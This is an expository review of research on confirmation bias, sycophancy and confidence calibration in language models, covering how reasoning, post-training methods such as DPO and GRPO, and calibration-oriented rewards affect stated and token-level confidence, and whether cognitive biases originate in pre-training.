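The most encouraging result in *DERELAB* is for Qwen3 32B on default reasoning. With thinking turned on, its accuracy rose from 31% to 87% after defeating facts and fell from 98% to 88% after supporting facts, so the gap almost disappeared. Part of the change came from a lower tendency to say yes, but the overall improvement is still large.

Thinking does not reliably prevent the gap, however. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap on default reasoning was 0.67, the same as Qwen3 32B without thinking, though its gap on inheritance problems was zero. When the correct answer changed between the start and the end of a set of facts, GPT-5-mini wrongly kept its first answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

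Qwen3 32B was also evaluated on the number game, where thinking lowered its ratio of contradicting tests. With thinking on, the same model was therefore much better at accepting counterevidence but looked for it less. Seeking and accepting evidence seem to be separate abilities, and a good score on one is a poor guide to the other.

### Weak, irrelevant and lucky evidence

A good reasoner should also be more confident after strong evidence than after weak. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this with two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They asked questions with no supporting passage, with the correct passage, or with an altered one, and recorded the model's stated confidence. For example, one question was which organelles animal cells use to convert food into energy. The "conflicting" passage gives chloroplasts as the answer instead of mitochondria, while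 the "coincidental" passage gives the correct answer but reaches it by luck, for instance through a vague memory.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Passage | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Correct | 0.986 | 92% |
| Correct, with contradictions added | 0.977 | 91% |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 68% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 70% |
| Coincidental | 0.902 | 88% |

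Confidence rose after correct evidence, as it should. But irrelevant passages lowered it more than conflicting ones did, although irrelevant text should leave it unchanged. Adding contradictions to a correct passage made almost no difference. After coincidental passages, GPT-4o adopted many of the right answers while its confidence stayed roughly the same. This caution is reasonable if the answer was a lucky guess, but odd given that the model had just adopted it.

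Most worryingly, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average confidence on school mathematics from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

These averages measure confidence in whatever answer the model gives, including one it has just switched to. The Bayesian rules that Kim and colleagues use apply to a fixed hypothesis, so a high average after conflicting evidence does not by itself violate them.

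In a separate test, every passage contained the right answer, but some versions seemed more reliable than others. The versions contrasted an authority with an anonymous post, an experiment with a witness's observation, recent with old information, or detailed with vague text. Both models stated higher confidence after reading the more reliable-looking version, though their accuracy and calibration did not always improve. This suggests that they respond to signs of reliability, at least when the text makes them obvious. These results do not establish confirmation bias, because Kim and colleagues did not compare how the models treated evidence for and against their own first answers.

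### When the hypothesis belongs to the user

Some researchers use "confirmation bias" in another sense. In *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, Kim and Torr (2025) use "input confirmation bias" to mean a model's tendency to go along with an assumption in the prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks which health risks science has proven MSG, a flavour enhancer, to cause. A model is likely to list alleged harms instead of questioning the premise, although the scientific consensus is that MSG is safe.

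They do give a reason for calling this confirmation bias. They argue that a model's answer depends on a mixture of hidden factors, and that the wording of the prompt changes how much weight each factor gets. A leading question therefore skews the model's starting point, and its answer reinforces that starting point at the expense of the alternatives. This does resemble confirmation bias if a model's "existing belief" is whatever the prompt has just made likely.

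But this stretches the term too far. Every prompt changes a model's likely output, so this definition would make it hard to separate bias from following instructions. Kim and Torr accept that a one-sided answer is fine when the user really wants one. More importantly, the assumption in a question may contradict the answer the model would otherwise give. Suppose a model answers a neutral question by stating that MSG is safe, then lists its dangers when the question presumes them. The second answer follows the user's assumption instead of the model's original answer, which is close to the opposite of confirmation bias and much closer to sycophancy.

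The user may well have confirmation bias, though. Someone who suspects MSG is harmful and asks only about its risks is searching as one-sidedly as the people in Nickerson's review who asked strangers questions suited to extroverts, and a compliant model then supplies the evidence. Asking what current research concludes about MSG avoids much of this, but a neutral question doesn't help when a model is testing a bad hypothesis of its own.

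An experiment could distinguish confirmation bias from a tendency to accept the user's framing by asking the model a neutral question, then asking leading questions in both directions in new conversations. A model that merely accepts the user's framing should agree in both directions, while a model with confirmation bias should agree more readily when the framing matches its neutral answer, and by more than its confidence in that answer justifies.

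## Does training after pre-training make models surer of their answers?

Most of the models in the experiments so far had already been post-trained as assistants or reasoners, so their results can't show which stage of training shaped their confidence. Developers of open models often release both the base model and its post-trained version, so researchers can compare their answers to the same questions to see what post-training changed.

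### Before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made this comparison with the same six open models they had used to test whether it matters whose turn an answer appears in. They asked each base model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then tested the post-trained version of each model twice, first with the same plain prompt and then with the chat template, the markers that divide a text into user and assistant turns. The table shows averages over the six models.

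| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027. The post-trained models were more accurate, so the worse scores must come from their confidence. The size of the effect varied greatly between models. With the plain prompt, post-training raised ECE by only 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.322 for Gemma 3 4B. That version of Gemma was right 57% of the time and had an ECE of 0.38, so its average confidence was probably about 0.95. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but Gemma's Brier score of 0.38 is too high for that, so the figures probably cover only the option it chose.)

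Base models were much less well calibrated when asked about their confidence. With P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true, average ECE was 0.10 before post-training and 0.27 after it, using the plain prompt both times. With stated percentages, it rose from 0.39 to 0.55. Three-quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so any habit of giving high numbers leads to an especially large error. Still, post-training can't be the only source of overconfident percentages if base models give them too.

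### One answer, two readings

A post-trained model gives different answers from its base model, which complicates comparing their confidence. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by feeding the post-trained model's answers to the base model and averaging the probabilities that the base model gives to their tokens. The answers and their accuracy therefore stay the same, and only the confidence differs. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, which is harder for these models.

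| Post-trained model | TriviaQA: own reading | TriviaQA: base model's reading | Natural Questions: own reading | Natural Questions: base model's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

The base model's confidence reading was much better calibrated in every case, though it was still poorly calibrated on Natural Questions. However, a model usually assigns lower probability to another model's text than to its own. That alone would lower the base model's reading, which would improve calibration without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

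The results for temperature scaling, which only rescales confidence, support this more modest interpretation. On Llama's trivia answers, temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.023 and a Brier score of 0.170, compared with 0.031 and 0.172 for the base model's reading. Post-training seems to have raised the overall level of the token probabilities without destroying the information in them. Tan and colleagues also found that a linear transformation of the post-trained model's internal activity recovered most of the base model's calibration.

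Researchers can use OLMo 2 to find out which stage of post-training matters, because its developers released a version from each one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass a program's check. Tan and colleagues measured ECE on TriviaQA after each stage.

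| Confidence reading | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement among samples (semantic entropy) | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Tan and colleagues' conclusion that all these kinds of post-training harm calibration holds only for the token probabilities. The calibration of stated confidence improved from stage to stage, perhaps because the model became better at following the request for a number. Even for this one model, then, it is too simple to say that post-training causes overconfidence. The figures also don't include the model's accuracy at each stage, so some of the changes in ECE could come from changes in accuracy.

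### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. They measure confidence by agreement among 50 sampled answers, grouped by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same.

Their argument starts from the penalty used in pre-training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and the answer is A for 60 of them and B for the other 40. If the model answers A with probability q, its average penalty is

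−0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q).

The penalty is 0.696 at q = 0.7 and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at q = 0.6. An overconfident model can therefore lower its penalty by becoming less confident, and an underconfident one by becoming more confident. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty.

The next step is to assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy to learn, though it probably doesn't find the best possible model. If correcting the model's confidence is easy, pre-training will already have done it.

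Whether this correction is easy depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to make the answer "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, which could be "Paris", "It's" or "The". To do that, it needs some indication of how likely each beginning is to lead to "Paris", but not of whether "Paris" is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has this information at every point in its answer, the correction takes only a small addition to its calculations.

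This condition often fails when a model reasons before answering. Before a long calculation, a model usually can't predict the result, so it can't adjust its first token to make a particular result more or less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect even base models to be miscalibrated when they use chain of thought.

### Why rewarding correct answers sharpens them

Reinforcement learning replaces the logarithmic penalty with a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the same 100 questions, the average reward is

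0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The average reward is highest when q = 1. A model that answers A 60% of the time averages 0.52, while one that always answers A averages 0.60, so the reward favours complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. The logarithmic penalty would have prevented this, because it becomes infinite when a model gives the true answer a probability of zero.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, shows how this works in practice. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Each response then gets an advantage,

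A = (r − m) / σ,

where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. With six right responses out of eight, m is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so the right responses have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. The same thing happens each time the question comes up, until all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong. At that point the rewards are identical and the question has no further effect.

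This calculation doesn't depend on how confident the model was, so a lucky guess and a careful proof receive the same advantage if both are right. A model that gives only right responses gets the maximum reward, even if it divides its probability among several of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that any optimal solution puts all the probability on a single response. But any chance of a wrong response lowers the expected reward, so the reward always pushes the model towards certainty. On new questions that resemble the training questions, the model may keep that certainty without being right.

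### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Two of their datasets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions. The researchers prompted the models to give a short answer, a full sentence or a chain of thought.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, though they were much less accurate than the large ones. A small model can be calibrated because calibration only requires its confidence to match how often it is right, and its answers can vary a lot when its confidence is low.

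The post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The closest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. SFT uses the same logarithmic penalty as pre-training, so the theory predicts this difference, at least on questions like those in the training data.

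For OLMo, calibration based on agreement among samples was better after DPO than after SFT, the reverse of the Mistral result. However, the OLMo measure used entropy, which describes how spread out the answers are, not the probability that an answer is right. The Mistral comparison is therefore the better test of the theory, although it involves only one family of models.

Chain of thought broke base models' calibration in mathematics by making them underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts were wrong, so its share of the 50 samples was well below 100%. For example, if the most common answer made up 35 of the 50 samples on every question and was right on 98% of the questions, confidence would be 0.70 and accuracy 0.98. Post-trained models using chain of thought were also underconfident on the school problems,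 but they were overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level ones.

To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues made small changes to five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and trained them to predict, from the question alone, which answers they would give. In the chain-of-thought setting, this meant predicting the result without doing the reasoning. The models that learned to predict their own answers well were also better calibrated. This correlation across models and answer styles doesn't prove that the ability to predict one's own answers causes calibration, but it helps explain why the same base model can be calibrated when it answers at once and miscalibrated when it reasons first.

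### Confidence during reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues measured how confidence changed while they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end it was almost equally confident in all its answers.

Its accuracy rose too, so some increase in confidence was justified. To measure the unjustified part, Ma and colleagues used the positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only groups of answers whose average confidence exceeds their accuracy. The PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They present these as results on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, but the numbers match their averages over five mathematics benchmarks with confidence taken from token probabilities. On those benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ordinary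 ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248.

The PCE figures need some caution. PCE is part of ECE in the formula that Ma and colleagues give, so it can't exceed ECE, yet they report a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. They may have averaged the gap over the overconfident groups alone. If so, the rise in PCE means that the gap grew within those groups, which could happen even if fewer answers fell into them. PCE also includes correct answers in the overconfident groups, so it doesn't directly measure confidence in wrong answers.

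The drop in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is clearer evidence that confidence became less informative. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, which is barely above chance.

Two later studies also trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone. One is by Wang and colleagues, who found that small reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 0.5. The other is *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, by Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026). The table shows the results for stated confidence before and after training. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the average confidence if all the miscalibration is overconfidence.

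| Study | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Wang and colleagues | General questions | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.92 → 0.95 |

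On mathematics, the stated confidence of all three models became better calibrated. It was already above 0.9 before reinforcement learning and had little room to rise, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as accuracy improved. In the study by Fan and colleagues, confidence seems hardly to have changed while accuracy rose by 27 percentage points.

The results on general questions are more worrying because training on mathematics made Wang and colleagues' model slightly less accurate on them, but its implied confidence still rose slightly, by about 0.03.

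### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Programs can't check the answers to many questions, so developers often train assistants with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of responses and then scores new ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct. An assistant trained to get high scores from such a model learns to be overconfident.

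Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to the score of any response containing "certainly". The assistant then scores highest by using the word every time, so "certainly" no longer distinguishes well-supported answers from poorly supported ones. A reward for correctness alone changes the probabilities of the answers themselves but doesn't favor confident wording, because "certainly 37" and "perhaps 37" earn the same score.

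Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a second explanation, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. In this account, training a model to produce the preferred response concentrates its probability on one answer, leaving little for alternatives that might also be correct. This would affect token probabilities even if the wording stayed neutral.

These explanations are plausible, but preference training doesn't always make stated confidence less well calibrated. OLMo 2's stated confidence was better calibrated after DPO than before it. DPO trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, so the outcome may depend on which responses people preferred as well as on the method.

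### Rewarding calibration as a test

If the reward causes overconfidence, changing the reward should change confidence. One method, called RLCR, asks the model to state a confidence c after its answer and gives it the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. Lowering the confidence of the wrong answer to 0.1 would reduce its penalty to 0.01.

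The best policy is to state the true probability of being right. If that probability is p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²],

which is highest at c = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In principle, it has no reason to give bad answers just so that it can be accurately pessimistic about them.

All three studies compared this reward with one for correctness alone. The table shows accuracy followed by the ECE of stated confidence.

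| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Reward for correctness | Brier-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | General questions | 43.9%, 0.515 | 44.0%, 0.312 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 |
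| Fan and colleagues | Code | Code | 58.1%, 0.182 | 55.3%, 0.075 |

Calibration was better with the Brier-based reward in every row, though by very different amounts. Each study started from the same model and changed the training objective, so this is good causal evidence that the reward affects confidence. It doesn't show that the reward for correctness caused the overconfidence, because Qwen3-8B was already overconfident before this training.

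The studies disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that it must, at least for an overconfident model trained on both goals together. They reason that making right responses more probable also tends to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. But their calculation of what calibration requires treats accuracy as fixed. Rising accuracy justifies some of the extra confidence, so the conflict could be milder than their proof implies.

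Their results are also less clear than they suggest. They point to AIME 2024, where accuracy was 40.0% with the reward for correctness and 32.8% with RLCR, but the difference averaged over all five mathematics benchmarks was less than a percentage point. Fan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by two to three points, while Wang and colleagues found no drop.

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, a method that rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately. The reasoning earns a reward for being correct, and the confidence statement loses points according to its distance from a target. The target combines the correctness of that response with the share of correct responses in its group, which is a steadier guide to the question's difficulty. They report 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. Wang and colleagues got a similar ECE from DCPO in mathematics (0.122), but Fan and colleagues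 got 0.217, slightly worse than with the reward for correctness. The method's advantage evidently depends on details of the training.

### Why stated confidence is hard to retrain

Calibration rewards are limited because a model in reinforcement learning can only learn from what it writes. If it states a confidence of 0.95 almost every time, it rarely writes 0.3 and so rarely receives the higher reward that 0.3 would have earned. Wang and colleagues show that training pushes a model towards or away from a particular number in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. The probability of a number that appears in 1% of responses therefore changes very slowly, even if that number would be far better than the usual one.

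During their RLCR training, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted probability among a few confidence values it used often, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy differed by 39.1 percentage points between two mathematics benchmarks, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7 points.

They therefore added a stage of supervised training, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and each response receives a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model was right in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one. CalibSFT trains the model to state these targets, with equal amounts of training for each, but to imitate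 the reasoning only from right responses.

With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, and accuracy rose slightly. CalibSFT alone also worked fairly well, with an ECE of 0.142 on mathematics. But it lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612, so a model can learn a more sensible range of confidence scores without learning which answers should get high ones.

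Fan and colleagues use two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of a written number. The model's confidence is the probability of the high token divided by the combined probability of both. This value can change smoothly, so training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better number. When they removed the direct adjustment and kept the rest of the method, calibration became much worse in both mathematics and code.

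### Training on the model's own majority answer

All of these rewards depend on someone knowing the right answer. When nobody does, a developer can ask the model the same question many times, treat its most common answer as correct, and train the model to give that answer more often. Machine learning researchers also use the term "confirmation bias" for what happens when such a model learns its own mistakes as if they were correct. The name fits fairly well, because the answer the model already favors determines what counts as evidence for that answer.

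Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.4, and some other answer with probability 0.1. Each update multiplies the probability of the majority answer by 1.5, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

| Answer | Start | After one update | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
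| Other | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | less than 0.01 |

The model has become almost certain of a wrong answer without receiving any information. If a program had checked the answers and the update had favoured the right one, the right answer's probability would have risen to 0.50 after one update, ahead of the wrong answer's 0.42.

The same procedure helps when the majority is right, so its value depends on how often the majority is false. Nakkiran and colleagues' results help estimate this, because they define confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. In a calibrated model, an answer with 70% of the samples is right 70% of the time, so 30% of such majorities are false. This should be roughly true of base models that answer directly. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right. On harder mathematics, where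 post-trained models were overconfident, false majorities must be more common than they would be in a calibrated model with the same shares.

Some false majorities are impossible to spot by counting answers. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question, 61% of their raw confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1, meaning the model got every attempt at those questions right or every attempt wrong. If every attempt is wrong, any majority answer is false, however large the majority.

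A developer can reduce the damage by training only on questions where the majority is large. A threshold of 80% would exclude the example above, and in a calibrated model no more than 20% of the remaining majority answers would be wrong. But the developer has to count the answers before training begins. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time on each of 100 questions, and that answer is right on 60 of them. After enough updates, it will give the same answers nearly 100% of the time and still be right on only 60 questions, so the size of the majority will no longer indicate how reliable an answer is.

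Another option is to train on all the sampled answers in proportion to how often they appeared. In the example, the training data would then contain the wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 40%, matching the model's current probabilities. Those probabilities would stay the same on average, as in Pólya's urn, although chance could still push them either way. This removes the systematic drift, but there is no reason to expect the model to improve without information from outside the loop, such as a program that checks some of the answers.

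## Are the biases already present in the pre-trained model?

Post-training can make a model more confident in its answers, but the model's biases in handling evidence may have a different source. For example, if an irrelevant number influences a post-trained model's estimates, the base model may have had the same bias, or post-training may have introduced it. Pre-training may also have left a tendency that nobody could observe until the model had learned to answer questions properly.

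Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it shows whether a bias grew during post-training, but not whether pre-training made the model prone to it. To find that out, researchers need to train at least two base models on each of at least two sets of post-training examples. The bias probably comes from post-training if it depends on which examples were used, but if it depends on the base model regardless of the examples, its source predates post-training.

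### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses. Of the three biases they studied, the closest to confirmation bias is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent. People tend to accept the argument anyway because they already believe the conclusion.

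The control arguments had the same form but used made-up words, such as "all zint are thade". The score is a model's accuracy on arguments where believability pointed to the right answer minus its accuracy on the control arguments, so zero means no bias.

| Model | Stage | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | Base | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.19 | 0.55 |
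| GPT-3.5 davinci-003 | Instruction tuning and human feedback | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 11B | Base | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 11B | Instruction tuning | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A model that can't do the task will score close to zero for bias, because it will answer believable and made-up arguments equally badly. A base model's near-zero score therefore doesn't establish that instruction tuning created the bias. The base version of T5 gets 23% on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%. In another of the tests, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were.

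Itzhak and colleagues also tested base models with a few examples in the prompt, which can help them understand the format. Most of the models' bias scores stayed low, but Mistral's score for the certainty effect, a preference for a guaranteed prize over a risky one with a higher average value, rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Its instruction-tuned version had scored 0.29 without examples. At least one base model could therefore show one of the biases as strongly as its instruction-tuned version, and the researchers left open where the biases come from.

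### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) returned to the question with a fuller comparison in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the training data for both are public. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each base model on both collections. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights, to help distinguish effects of the data from chance differences.

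They measured 32 biases in the resulting twelve models, with 1,000 cases for each bias. Most of the tests put the model in the role of a manager making a decision. An anchoring test, for instance, has a neutral prompt, where the model chooses what share of resources to allocate, and a matched prompt, where it first answers whether the share will be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answer shifted in the direction expected of people.

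Changing only the seed changed the bias scores considerably. The standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, was about 0.10 for OLMo with Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 with Flan. One OLMo run scored −0.53 for status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are), and another run on the same data scored 0.27. Averaging over the seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

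To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space, which they call a bias vector. They then grouped the models by base model or by instruction data and measured how well each grouping separated the points. One measure, the silhouette score, is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 if the grouping explains nothing.

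| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 bias scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Chosen by an algorithm (k-means) | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by instruction data every time, and two other measures of clustering gave the same result. Grouping by base model even matched or beat k-means, an algorithm that finds groups without using any information about the models' training.

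Still, 0.104 is much closer to 0 than to 1. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. So although Itzhak and colleagues call pre-training the main source of the biases, its effect is the larger of two rather small ones.

The last column reports a check on six models that other groups had tuned, three from Llama 2 7B and three from Mistral 7B. Some were tuned on Tulu-2 and others on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The result was similar, but it is useful rather than strong evidence, because six models can be divided into two sets of three in only ten ways, and a random division would match the one by base model a tenth of the time.

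### The biases that matter here

The clustering covers 32 biases, from stereotyping to loss aversion. Only a few of them concern how a model treats its existing beliefs or early information. The table shows the average scores of those few over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of past investment) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
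| Conservatism (updating too little on new evidence) | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Itzhak and colleagues treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero for the tests with 1,000 cases. The average scores for confirmation bias and escalation of commitment all fall inside that range. The experiment therefore found no overall confirmation bias to trace, and its general conclusion about 32 biases is not evidence about confirmation bias. Conservatism was outside the range only for OLMo fine-tuned on Flan, so it did not appear consistently with either the base model or the fine-tuning data.

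Anchoring was about 0.10 higher in T5 than in OLMo, while the choice of instruction data made almost no difference. But the three runs of T5 with Tulu-2 scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01, so the average is not very reliable.

Belief bias is the clearest case. After tuning, it was about 0.30 higher on average in T5 than in OLMo, and the instruction data again made little difference. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03, so neither showed the bias in either direction. If pre-training was responsible, it gave the two models different dispositions that appeared only after tuning. Itzhak and colleagues call these latent biases. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they inferred it from how the tuned models behaved and did not observe it in the base models.

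### Does "the base model" mean "the text"?

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their training text. OLMo has 7 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token. T5 has 11 billion, uses separate components for processing input and generating output, and learned to fill gaps in a passage. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to instruction tuning.

Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike, since both have about 7 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token. The check on these models therefore makes it less likely that architecture and objective fully explain the difference. But their developers have not published the pre-training text, so outsiders cannot tell what in it might have produced the difference. Isolating the effect of the text would require pre-training two copies of the same architecture on different collections of text, then tuning both in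 the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered a similar experiment but ruled it out because of the cost.

Their tuning method may also have overstated the base model's influence. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their versions of T5 tuned on Flan had an average belief bias of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the developers' Flan-T5. For status quo bias, the figures were 0.19 and 0.86. If the tuning was too weak to reproduce Flan-T5's biases, the results probably understate how much instruction data can affect bias.

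Research on calibration gives another reason to suspect this. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning worsened LLaMA-7B's calibration, but that training only a few weights limited the damage. The Llama 2 and Mistral models had undergone full fine-tuning, which partly addresses the concern. However, all these models are old, and the main experiment used only instruction tuning, without the preference training and reinforcement learning that newer assistants go through.

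### Anchoring before and after tuning

Some newer base models are already susceptible to anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) converted 100 numerical questions to multiple choice with nine options. Before each question, they added a sentence about a slot machine, which included an irrelevant number (the anchor). In one example, the right answer was 27 days, the low anchor was 15 and the high anchor was 49. The control prompt had a string of Xs in place of the number.

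They calculated each model's average estimate from the probabilities it gave to the options. The table shows how far an anchor moved that estimate, as a fraction of the range of options.

| Model | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −0.112 | +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | −0.141 | +0.202 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.035 | +0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.063 | +0.023 |

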